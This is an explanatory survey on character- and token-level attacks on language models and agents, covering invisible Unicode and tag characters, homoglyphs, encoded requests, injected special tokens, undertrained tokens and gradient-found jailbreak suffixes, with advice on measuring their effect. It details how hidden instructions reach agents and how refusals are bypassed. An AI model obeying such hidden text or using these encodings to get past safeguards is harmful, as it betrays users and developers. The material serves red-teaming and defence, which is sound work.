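# Character-level attacks on language models and on the agents built from them

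## How text becomes model input

A character-level attack changes the spelling or encoding of a text to make a language model behave differently, often without changing what a person reads. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants run on language models, and so do agents, which are programs that use a model's output to trigger actions such as opening a web page or moving a robot arm. The text on a screen goes through several conversion steps before it reaches the network, and character-level attacks exploit the difference between the text people see and the converted input the model receives.

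*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Google Translate's English-to-Russian model at the time. The model translated "paypal" as "PayPal". When the input used the Cyrillic letter "а" instead of the Latin "a", which looks the same in most fonts, the model returned "папа", the Russian for "father".

### Glyphs, code points and bytes

The word "bank" appears on screen as four glyphs, the shapes that a font supplies. The computer stores it as four code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters: U+0062 for "b", U+0061 for "a", and so on. A font tells the computer which glyph to draw for each code point, but nobody can reliably infer the code point from the glyph. For example, the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) usually has the same glyph as the Latin "a". Some code points have no glyph by design, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), which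 marks a place where a line may break.

Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) displayed all 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It kept the 130 that had no visible effect, but cautions that some of these may still show up in certain browsers or text editors. A tester should therefore check that an input looks harmless in the program the victim would use.

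Computers store and send text by turning its code points into bytes, usually with UTF-8. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.5% of all websites use this encoding. *RFC 3629* (Yergeau, 2003) defines UTF-8 as using one to four bytes per character. Characters in the older ASCII set, which covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte each, and Yergeau notes that plain ASCII text is already valid UTF-8. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes. A zero-width space takes three, as does a full-width letter, the wide form of a Latin letter used in East Asian typesetting.

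| Version of "bank" | Code points | Bytes | Bytes in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 4 | 62 61 6E 6B |
| With a Cyrillic "а" | 4 | 5 | 62 D0 B0 6E 6B |
| With three zero-width spaces between the letters | 7 | 13 | 62 E2 80 8B 61 E2 80 8B 6E E2 80 8B 6B |
| In full-width letters | 4 | 12 | EF BD 82 EF BD 81 EF BD 8E EF BD 8B |

Only the full-width version looks different on most screens, and readers still recognize it as the same word. A program that compares bytes treats the four versions as different words. The counts also provide a crude check on English text, since having more bytes than code points means the text contains non-ASCII characters. Curly quotation marks and accented names also cause this mismatch, so it is a reason to look closer but not proof of an attack.

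### Normalisation

Some systems normalise text before processing it further, because Unicode often allows several encodings of what is, for most purposes, one character. For example, "Ç" can be a single code point or a "C" followed by a separate code point for the cedilla. Normalisation converts such equivalents into one standard form, so that a simple comparison shows whether two strings match.

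The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two encodings of "Ç", represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may look different, such as "¼" and "1/4". NFC normalizes only canonically equivalent sequences, combining letters and accents into single characters where it can. NFKC also normalizes compatibility equivalents. In the example above, it turns full-width "bank" into plain "bank" but leaves the Cyrillic letter and the zero-width spaces unchanged.

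NFKC normalisation can change the meaning of text. It turns "i⁹" into "i9", for example, which is a different statement in a mathematical text. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Developers therefore differ in whether and how they normalise text, so testers need to look up what the system under test does.

### Tokens and vectors

Next, a program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model processes. It uses a vocabulary that the developers fix before they train the model. Many early systems used a dictionary of whole words and mapped every word outside it to a single "unknown" token, so a misspelt "bank" and a misspelt "river" became the same token.

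Subword tokenisation reduces that loss by splitting rare words into smaller pieces. The most common method is byte-pair encoding, which was originally a data compression technique. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. For example, a tokeniser might learn to join "a" and "n", then "an" and "k", then "b" and "ank", which makes "bank" a single entry. It then applies the same joins to new text. If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin one in "bank", the tokeniser can't make the first join, so it can't make the later ones either. Zero-width spaces between the letters also block the joins, because they separate each letter from its usual neighbour.

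Current tokenisers rarely need an "unknown" token, because they can encode any text as bytes, of which there are only 256. Firestone and colleagues sort popular models by how they do this. Byte-level tokenisers build their whole vocabulary from bytes, so a token may begin or end in the middle of a character. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Llama 3 and the Qwen models up to Qwen3 work this way. Byte-fallback tokenisers build their vocabulary from whole characters and use a separate token for each byte only when nothing else covers the text. Mistral, Llama 2 and the first three generations of Gemma use this method. Gemma 3, for example, encodes an Old Church Slavonic letter found in a single fifteenth-century manuscript as three one-byte tokens. Llama switched from byte-fallback to byte-level between Llama 2 and Llama 3, so a tester cannot assume that a new release splits text the way its predecessor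 did.

Character and byte counts don't determine the number of tokens. Firestone and colleagues show a Serbian phrase of 12 code points and 23 bytes that becomes five tokens under Qwen3's vocabulary, and the opening of the Rigveda in Sanskrit, 9 code points and 27 bytes, that becomes twelve under one of OpenAI's. The only reliable way to get the token counts for the four versions of "bank" is to run the model's own tokeniser, which takes a few lines of code for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

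Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of values adjusted during training. The rest of the network works only with vectors. It doesn't receive the shapes of the characters, so any information it has about the resemblance between Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" comes from its training text.

Firestone and colleagues argue that two strings that look the same but differ in code points must come out as different tokens in every tokeniser. That is right if both strings are intact when they are split into tokens, but software can delete or rewrite characters before then. Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters had no effect on three models: a toxic-comment detector, a name recogniser, and an emotion classifier. They suspect that the tokenisers ignored the characters or that the training data had contained them. A failed attack can thus mean either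 that the model coped with the odd input or that the input never reached it, and a tester has to inspect the tokens to know which.

### Attacks before chat models

Early work attacked text classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "positive" and "negative". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used a news classifier's parameters to estimate which change of letter would do the most damage. Replacing the "d" in "mood" with a capital "P" moved an article about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", at 95% confidence. The attack succeeded in 98.16% of attempts on the undefended classifier, while the median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, a program that does not need the parameters. It misspelt the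 words that most affected the classification, so that a dictionary-based model processed them as "unknown", and accuracy fell by 68% on average. Accuracy also fell by 48% on a model that read single characters and needed no "unknown" token, so the missing dictionary entry cannot be the whole explanation. *HotFlip* had found something similar in its own character-level model, whose internal representation of "pas!t" was closer to "pasturing" than to "past". *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tried such edits, along with swaps of near-synonyms, on commercial services. It reports a 100% success rate on film reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment classifiers, and human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

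An attentive reader could spot all of these edits. Fraudsters were already using invisible ones. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts how a 2018 phishing campaign slipped links past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by putting zero-width characters inside them. *Fall of Giants* applied the trick to machine-learning services, and two months later Boucher and colleagues extended it to four kinds of edit: invisible characters, look-alikes, control characters that reorder the displayed text, and control characters that delete some of it. They tested eight models, three of them commercial. On a task with three possible labels, an attacker who wanted a particular label got it in up to 80.0% of attempts with five edits, compared with about 33% without edits, since the wanted label is already the correct one about a third of the time. An automated search picked the best edits from many candidates, and five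 edits at random places would succeed less often.

### What a chat model adds: refusals

A classifier can only give a wrong label, but a chat model can also do something its developers tried to prevent, mainly through refusal training. After a model has learnt to predict text, developers train it further on sample conversations and graded answers, including requests it should decline. The model then tends to refuse certain inputs. It learns this tendency from examples that are mostly ordinarily written text, so an unusual sequence of tokens with the same meaning may fall outside what the training covered.

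There is some evidence that the way text is split into tokens can by itself change a model's response. Firestone and colleagues cite experiments by Geh and colleagues (2025) in which models responded very differently to the same prompt when it was split into different tokens, sometimes against their safety training. Firestone and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that look-alike characters could have this effect for a user who does not control the tokeniser.

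### Two attackers and two harms

The attacker may be the user who types the prompt. This user wants to get an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold, or to get text past an automatic filter. The user knows what the prompt contains, so it only needs to look normal if someone else will review it.

The attacker may also be a third party whose text the model reads while working. Software joins the user's request and the contents of a web page, for example, into one sequence of tokens, and instructions planted in the page can then interfere with the user's own. This is indirect prompt injection. Invisible text is useful to the attacker here because the user may look at the same page. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on a security blog, describes a demonstration by Riley Goodside that used tag characters, a block of Unicode that mirrors ASCII and that many programs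 do not display. Seemingly simple text, pasted into ChatGPT, carried hidden instructions that made it call an image generator. This is a third-party attack even though the user pastes the text, because someone else wrote the hidden words. The post adds that requiring a person to approve an agent's actions offers little protection if the text they approve has invisible parts.

Character-level attacks can make a model less accurate, so that it misreads a question and answers it wrongly, or gives a review the wrong label. Some people want this effect. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes rewriting exercises so that students can read them but chat models cannot. It also shows how much models have improved since 2021, because most popular ones recognised many of the look-alikes and restored the original characters. They still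 missed some, including a variant of the digit "7" that Gemini failed to identify. A model that cannot identify a character may still answer the question correctly, so a test of accuracy has to score the answers.

The other harm is an unsafe or hijacked action, where the model gives help it should refuse or an agent does what an outsider wants. A fall in accuracy does not show that this will happen, since a confused model may do nothing useful, but the same input can cause both. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, a sentence appears on the screen as "Send money to account 1234", but its digits are encoded in reverse order, so the French translation names account 4321. This counts as one translation error, but if a payment agent acted on the reversed number, the money would go to someone else.

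## Kinds of character-level and token-level input to test

Character-level inputs change the text itself, so anyone who can type into a chat box or publish a web page can send them. Token-level inputs exploit the tokeniser's vocabulary or where it splits the text. Some can also be sent as ordinary text, while others require access to the model's parameters or a way to pass token IDs directly to the model.

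In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) sorts character-level attacks into four families with fifteen subtypes. The families are Unicode control characters, look-alike characters, changes to the structure of words, and encodings such as Base64. The attacker in that study can write any text, try many variants and learn from failures, but sees only the model's replies (black-box access).

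Sarabamoun's list groups inputs by how an attacker makes them. A tester also needs to know whether the added characters only disturb the visible text or carry a message of their own, because the two cases need different scoring.

### Disturbing the text or carrying a message

A trivia question with zero-width spaces scattered through it is an example of a disturbing input. The spaces add no meaning, but they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, and the tester checks whether the model still gives the right answer. The effect is the difference between this result and the clean baseline, which is the result on the same question with no characters changed.

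*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) used the same character to help hide a second instruction, such as "Reply VIOLET", between the first two words of a trivia question. It encoded the instruction in binary, with a zero-width space for each 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for each 1. Each ASCII character takes eight binary digits, so the twelve characters of "Reply VIOLET" became 96 invisible ones. Since each question had a correct visible answer and a different hidden one, the reply showed which instruction the model had followed.

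A model can follow a hidden message only if it can decode the message, so a low compliance rate may reflect inability as much as caution. Graves measured compliance of at most 1.1% when the models had neither tools nor a hint about the encoding.

The same kinds of code points can carry a message or simply disturb the model. A row of variation selectors, for example, can spell out a sentence byte by byte, or it can be a meaningless sequence that an automated search kept because it changed the model's response. A tester who finds invisible characters in a suspicious document should therefore try to decode them before deciding what they were for.

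### Invisible characters

*Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) lists four zero-width characters: the space (U+200B), the non-joiner (U+200C), the joiner (U+200D) and the no-break space (U+FEFF). None of them is visible in English text, but in some other scripts the joiner and non-joiner visibly change how letters connect. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), which measures how much hidden data texts in different languages can hold, excludes both characters for Arabic and for scripts that merge consonants into combined shapes. Testers working in Hindi or Arabic should also exclude them, because they may make supposedly invisible input look misspelt.

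Variation selectors choose between versions of the character before them, such as a plain or a coloured check mark. Unicode has 256 of them (U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF). They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, and they survive copying and pasting. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six tokenisers and found that over 90% of the selectors take three tokens each in Llama 3.1's and four in the others, so long runs are easy to spot in the token count. For most models, they used suffixes of 800 selectors, which added roughly 3,000 tokens to a question of perhaps twenty. They searched for effective suffixes using the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Random selectors need no such access, but they worked far less often.

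Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) are the most compact way to hide English text. Each ASCII character has a counterpart U+E0000 higher, so "R" (U+0052) becomes U+E0052, and "Reply VIOLET" takes 12 invisible characters, compared with 96 in an eight-bit binary encoding. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) considers a benign use, in which a teacher hides text in an assignment to detect students who paste it into a chatbot. Deleting the whole block damages some legitimate text, such as the emoji flag of England, which is built from tag characters even though several papers call them deprecated.

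Sources disagree on whether models can read tags without hints or tools. Embrace The Red's blog post *Sneaky Bits* reports that many models treat tags directly as instructions, whereas other hidden encodings usually need a decoding prompt or a tool. Graves's later result, which also covers tags, was near zero without tools or hints. The post says some vendors had already introduced fixes, which may explain part of the difference, but the two sources did not test the same models. A tester should check whether each model reads tags directly.

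Other pairs of invisible characters can also carry binary messages. Embrace The Red uses two from mathematical notation, "invisible times" (U+2062) and "invisible plus" (U+2064). The letter "A" then takes eight characters, or 24 bytes. The encoding is inefficient, but it gets through a filter that removes only the four zero-width characters listed above.

Direction overrides (U+202D and U+202E) make text display in a different order from the one it is stored in, as with the reversed account number in the earlier payment example. They are less reliably invisible than the other characters here. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* excluded U+202E from its set because it changes the layout, and warns that U+202D can also change the layout in right-to-left text.

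### Look-alikes and styled letters

A tester using homoglyphs, which are look-alike characters such as the Cyrillic "а", has to choose what share of the letters to replace. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) varied this share in an attack on a RoBERTa classifier that detects machine-written text. Replacing 5% of characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the samples escape detection. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and replacing more did not increase that number. Chat models may respond differently, but the plateau is a good reason to test several rates instead of one extreme rate.

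The number of available homoglyphs, or look-alike characters, depends on the language. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* calculates that homoglyph substitution can hide 4.78 bits per character in English but less than one bit in some other languages. This capacity for hidden data depends on how many homoglyphs a language's frequent letters have, which also limits attacks that use homoglyphs to disrupt a model. The substitutions in a homoglyph test designed for English may therefore have few counterparts in another language.

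Styled letters look different from ordinary letters but are still legible. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (Daniel and Pal, 2024) lists more than twenty sets, including bold and script letters from mathematics, full-width letters, circled letters and small capitals. Daniel and Pal also tried upside-down text and letters overloaded with accents. They asked fifteen models the harmless question "Can you understand me?" in these styles, and the errors often reflected what the characters are normally used for. Phi-3 Mini interpreted letters in "blackboard bold", which mathematicians use for sets of numbers, as a question about complex numbers. When the letters came from the set that produces flag emojis, it listed countries. GPT-3.5 answered most styles with a Python program.

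These models are at least two generations old, and the larger ones, such as GPT-4, could already read and write many of the styles. The errors still show why a test needs more than one set, since each set has its own associations in the training data. Including both mathematical letters and small capitals can also reveal whether the system normalises its input, because NFKC normalisation turns mathematical letters into plain ones but leaves small capitals unchanged.

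### Typos, reordering and odd spacing

Misspelt words, swapped letters and stray spaces are visible, but readers usually forgive them. They also occur in text that no attacker has touched. They mostly use ordinary code points, except for unusual Unicode spaces. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) finds that tokenizers often split altered words almost into single characters.

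That fragmentation alone does limited damage. The same paper tested Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models on school-level maths problems split into single characters, with no letters changed, and accuracy fell by less than 10%. Accuracy fell less for larger models. If misspellings cause a much bigger fall, the more likely cause is that the model cannot identify the intended word.

A typo test needs a rule for where typos may go, because a typo that breaks the code or the answer format will lower the score for reasons unrelated to how well the model reads. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) doubles a letter or replaces it with one from a neighbouring key, but only in the natural-language part of the task, leaving the system prompt and answer format intact. In one set of coding tasks, it changes only the written description inside the program.

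### Whole-text encodings

An encoding rewrites the entire request in another notation. Base64 represents bytes with 64 printable characters and turns "bank" into "YmFuaw==". Hexadecimal gives "62616E6B". A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places gives "onax". A person can see that the text is odd but usually can't read it. All the characters are plain ASCII, so a check for unusual characters finds nothing. The tokeniser cuts the string into fragments unrelated to the original words.

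An encoded request contains none of the original words, so the model must decode it before it can obey or refuse. This differs from a homoglyph or a typo, which leaves most of the text intact and lets the model guess the rest from context. Encoded text carries a message, as hidden tags do, but it is visible. Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar digits and symbols, is a borderline case because most people can read it without decoding anything.

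Sarabamoun attributes the success of encoded requests partly to software that automatically decodes them before the model runs. A model running by itself has no such software, and the same paper contains evidence that models decode requests themselves. The visible reasoning of the DeepSeek models often showed them decoding the request, recognising it as harmful, starting to comply and then correcting themselves.

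A tester should begin with a harmless encoded question, such as one about the capital of France. If the model can't answer it, the tester can't learn anything about safety training from the model's failure to answer an encoded harmful request. More capable models are likely to decode more reliably, as Embrace The Red expects, so they may be more vulnerable to this kind of input, and earlier results may not apply to them.

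### Text that becomes special tokens

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, in which special tokens mark where the system's instructions, the user's turn and the model's reply begin and end. The software that runs the model normally inserts these tokens, but each one can also be written as a short string of ordinary characters, which looks like odd markup to a person reading the prompt. Unless the software guards against it, a user who types that string inserts the real special token, and the model can treat part of the user's text as something else, such as the beginning of its own answer.

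*MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested injected special tokens on four open-weight models with 440 unsafe requests. A judge model decided whether each answer complied. On average, the models complied with 28.0% of the plain requests and 62.0% of the requests with injected tokens. The rate under attack ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 2.5 to 87.3% for Llama 3.3.

Earlier special-token attacks did little better than plain requests in the same test, with averages between 25.6% and 34.7%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the software around the model, which wraps the user's text in its own markers and so breaks up the forged structure. Their own method accounts for this wrapping. If a tester pastes in a single marker and nothing happens, the system may still be vulnerable.

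The attacker needs to know the markers. These are public for open-weight models, so chatbots that host such models are exposed. Zhu and colleagues could not inject special tokens into chatbots with proprietary models, whose markers are secret. They instead attacked GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 indirectly, through programming interfaces. Many of these interfaces let the caller label each message by role, including as an earlier reply by the model, and the server then adds the special tokens itself.

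In the basic check, the tester sends a harmless message that contains a marker's written form and looks at the resulting tokens. If the reserved token appears, user text can change the structure of the conversation. The tester has to run the check in the software that serves the model, which may use different settings from the tokeniser on its own. A system that passes may still be vulnerable to this class of attack, since Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary tokens with similar vectors can partly replace the special ones.

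### Undertrained tokens

Some tokens in a tokeniser's vocabulary hardly ever occur in the text that the model learns from. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that was common only in the first collection therefore gets a token whose vector is barely adjusted in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave the paper its title. Byte-pair encoding creates more rare tokens because it keeps the intermediate pieces that it merges into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", which almost never occurs without its ending.

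A person sees an odd but legible word, a fragment of code or a phrase in another language. The code points are valid and often plain ASCII. The model may be unable to repeat the text, or it may make something up or start repeating itself.

Land and Bartolo find such tokens from the model's parameters. In many models an unused token's input vector shrinks towards zero during training, so unusually short vectors are suspicious. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, they compare each token's vector v with u, the average vector of tokens known to be unused:

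distance = 1 − (v · u) / (|v| |u|)

A small distance means that the token resembles the unused ones. The researchers then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. On OLMo, a model with public training data, they also tested every suitable token in the vocabulary. This confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 from the top 2%, so testing only the top 2% missed few.

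Confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary, but the number varies widely: 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. GPT-NeoX's tokeniser and model were trained on the same data, which probably explains its low count.

Reliably finding undertrained tokens requires access to the model's parameters, but users can enter many of them by typing. A list from one model can also work on another with the same tokeniser. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens they had identified in open models. A tester must check that the typed word produces the intended token, because a leading space can change the result and some tokens can't be produced by any text. The evidence here covers only garbled or wrong output. Land and Bartolo mention that undertrained tokens might help attackers get past refusals, but did not test this.

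### The same text in unusual tokens

A tokeniser normally cuts a given string in one standard way, called the canonical tokenisation. Llama 3's tokeniser cuts "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. Using the alternative tokens changes neither the text's appearance nor its code points. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) notes that the number of such alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

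Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, tested whether models still understand text split into tokens in unusual ways. On fifteen multiple-choice questions, accuracy declined gradually as the splits moved away from the standard ones, so the meaning largely survives small changes. They then searched for splits of harmful requests that made a compliant answer more likely, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic measure from 0 to 1 that rewards specific, relevant help. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2 and from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2. These scores average answer quality, so 0.275 does not mean that 27.5% of the attempts succeeded.

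Geh and colleagues attribute this to the narrow coverage of refusal training. They add that the model learns what words mean from far more text, enough for those meanings to carry over when words are split into tokens in unusual ways. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments don't test it directly.

This attack requires control of the token sequence. A remote user normally sends a string, which the server's tokeniser splits in the standard way. If an attacker splits "penguin" into "peng" and "uin", the server still receives "penguin" and splits it into "p" and "enguin". To keep the chosen split, the attacker must run the model or find a service that accepts token IDs instead of text. The search also requires the model's output probabilities, which many proprietary services withhold. A remote attacker can still force different splits by adding typos or zero-width spaces, but this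 also changes the text.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing, so splitting text into tokens in unusual ways adds little to what they can do. It is more useful for diagnosis, because the characters stay the same and any change in the answer must come from the tokens.

### Suffixes found with gradients

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known automated attack on chat models. GCG adds a string of tokens after a request and changes them step by step to make the model more likely to open its reply agreeably, for example with "Sure, here is". Like *HotFlip*, it chooses promising replacements using gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's parameters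 (white-box access). The resulting string usually looks like gibberish to a person, but it is made of ordinary characters, and its tokens can come from anywhere in the vocabulary.

The method got Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to give harmful answers to 99 of 100 test requests. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on other models. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna had learnt from ChatGPT's outputs.

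Transfer to recent models is much weaker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes found on the small Qwen3-4B against seven other models. The suffixes still worked on larger Qwen3 models in roughly a quarter of attempts. They worked in less than 2% of attempts on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A suffix from an old paper is therefore a poor test of a current commercial model, and its failure is not evidence that the model is generally robust.

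Even white-box results differ sharply between models. *AnchorRep* (2026) measured success rates of 77% on a Mistral model and 5% on Llama-3-8B, a difference it attributes to Meta's safety training. Measured success also depends on the scoring rule. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) got GCG to work on GPT-OSS-20B, but found that scoring replies by their opening words overstated success compared with using a judge model to assess their meaning. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) adapts GCG to place the added tokens before the request instead of after it.

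### The kinds compared

"Text" in the access column means that the attacker only needs to get text to the model.

| Kind | What a person sees | Change in code points | Change in tokens | Access needed | Disturbs or carries a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Usually nothing | Extra characters | Extra tokens, broken words | Text | Either |
| Variation selectors | Nothing after ordinary letters | Extra characters | Mostly three or four extra tokens each | Text; output probabilities to search for a suffix | Either |
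| Tag characters | Usually nothing | One extra character per hidden ASCII character | Extra tokens | Text | Mostly carries |
| Direction overrides | Normal text in a different order from the stored one | Control characters, reordered text | Stored order plus control characters | Text | Disturbs |
| Homoglyphs | Almost no change | Some letters replaced | Rare tokens, broken words | Text | Mostly disturbs |
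| Styled letters | Legible but unusual lettering | Most letters replaced | Rare tokens, often several per letter | Text | Disturbs |
| Typos, reordering, odd spacing | Careless writing | Small edits, sometimes unusual spaces | Shorter pieces | Text | Disturbs |
| Base64, hexadecimal, letter substitution | An unreadable string | All text replaced, usually by ASCII | Unrelated fragments | Text, and a model that can decode it | Carries |
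| Text read as special tokens | Odd markup | Ordinary characters | Reserved tokens that mark structure | Text and knowledge of the markers | Disturbs the conversation's structure |
| Undertrained tokens | An odd word or fragment | Valid characters, often ASCII | Tokens that the model hardly knows | Parameters to find them, text to use many of them | Disturbs |
| Unusual cuts | No change | None | Different tokens for the same string | Control of the token sequence | Disturbs |
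| Gradient-found suffixes | Usually gibberish | Extra visible characters | Extra tokens chosen by search | Parameters to find them, text to reuse them | Disturbs |

### Choosing a test set

If the concern is a user seeking a forbidden answer from a chat service, the input does not have to look innocent, so the test set should include encodings, styled letters and misspellings, plus special-token markers if the service runs an open-weight model. If a separate filter screens requests, the tester should send each input to both the filter and the model. The dangerous inputs are those that the filter misinterprets but the model interprets correctly. Zhu and colleagues found this gap with moderation models that were smaller than the chat models they protected. Low rates of homoglyphs are also worth testing, since even 5% let some texts past the RoBERTa detector.

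An agent that reads other people's web pages or documents should be tested first with invisible characters, both those that disturb the text and those that carry a message. These characters only matter if they reach the model. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* simulates a lossy copy and paste that strips out zero-width characters, but notes that some real tools keep them. The tester should therefore put a harmless instruction like Graves's in an actual page or file, let the agent fetch it in the usual way, and inspect the text that arrives. Pasting the same characters straight into the model would skip the steps that might remove them.

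A developer who worries more about accidents than attackers can start with typos, odd spacing and undertrained tokens, in the languages that users write. A developer about to release a model's parameters can use suffixes found by gradient search as a demanding test of refusals, and can split text into tokens in non-standard ways to see how far safety training depends on standard tokenisation. Someone testing a remote service can leave out non-standard tokenisations after confirming that the service accepts only text.

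## Measuring the effect on an open-weight model

A success rate under attack means little without the model's results on the unedited text for comparison. This comparison is easier with an open-weight model than with a hosted one, because the tester can keep a fixed copy of the model, repeat any run and inspect the tokens. A provider can change a hosted model during a test without telling anyone.

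### Prompts and the clean baseline

The tester chooses the prompts before seeing how the model handles any edit, to avoid dropping the ones that give dull results. Trivia questions with short answers, or reviews with known sentiment labels, suit a test of accuracy. A first test of refusals can use harmless requests. The tester puts a rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), such as "do not answer questions about cooking", and then asks about cooking. This shows whether an edit makes the model less likely to follow an instruction. Testing whether the edit weakens refusals learnt in training requires requests that the model was trained to refuse.

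A tester learns more from fifty different prompts than from ten prompts in five versions each. Versions of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the fourth and fifth add little information.

The tester next runs the clean prompts to get a baseline, using the same settings as for the edited prompts, including the system prompt, the conversation layout, the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. The tester should run the clean prompts at least twice. If 4% of the answers change between two identical runs, a 5% change after an edit is almost no evidence that the edit had an effect.

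Some researchers keep only the requests that the model refuses in plain form, so that a later success seems to come from the edit. This filter is sensible, but a model that refused a plain request once may comply with it on another run, and the tester would then credit the edit with a success that was due to chance. Running the plain versions again alongside the edited ones shows how often the model complies without the edit.

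### Applying an edit and checking that it is readable

Each edited set should contain one kind of edit at one rate, for example Cyrillic look-alikes for 5% of the letters. If a prompt contains look-alikes, zero-width spaces and typos, the tester can't tell which of them affected the model. Combinations are worth testing later, because a real attacker can use them. A program should make the edits from a recorded random seed so that others can reproduce the same text.

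The tester then checks that people can still read the result. For typos and look-alikes, the tester shows edited prompts to readers who haven't seen the originals and asks them to do the task, as the early studies of text classifiers did. For invisible characters, the tester opens the text in the program that the victim would use. A Base64 string isn't meant to be readable, so the tester only confirms that it decodes to the original.

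The model may also be unable to read the edited text. Asking it a few harmless questions with the same edit settles this. The questions have to go to the model under test, since a larger model in the same family may read text that a smaller one can't. The evaluator should also check the tokens at this stage, in case software removed the edit before the text reached the model.

### Scoring the answers

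The tester writes down the scoring rule before the run. For a trivia question whose answer is Paris, the rule can be as short as counting a reply as correct if it names Paris and no other city. Refusals are harder to score because a reply can decline and then help anyway, or agree and then produce nonsense.

A common way to score attacks is to search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot help" and count every reply without one as a success. With character-level edits, this method overcounts successful attacks, because a model that can't read its input often answers some other question without refusing. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, which proposes a benchmark for this problem, found that many of the jailbreaks (successful attempts to get past a model's refusals) that current evaluations identify may be hallucinations, meaning erroneous output that a scorer mistakes for a safety breach.

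The size of the error is easy to work out. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes:

reported rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

If the true success rate is 10%, and the program scores 95% of successes correctly but mistakes 20% of failures for successes, the reported rate is 27.5%, nearly three times the true one. Subtracting the clean baseline doesn't remove the error, because the program usually mistakes a larger share of failures for successes on the edited prompts, which produce the garbled replies. The tester should therefore read a random sample of replies from both sets, including replies the program scored as failures, and publish how often the program was wrong in each set.

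### Comparing pairs and reporting intervals

Since every edited prompt has a clean twin, the tester can compare them pair by pair. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 trivia questions correctly in plain text and 150 with 5% look-alikes. The totals show a fall of 10 percentage points. The pairs show more:

| | Correct with look-alikes | Wrong with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in plain text | 142 | 28 |
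| Wrong in plain text | 8 | 22 |

The edit cost the model 28 answers and the model gained 8, perhaps by luck. Only these 36 questions say anything about the effect of the edit. With b for the 28, c for the 8 and n for the 200 questions, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

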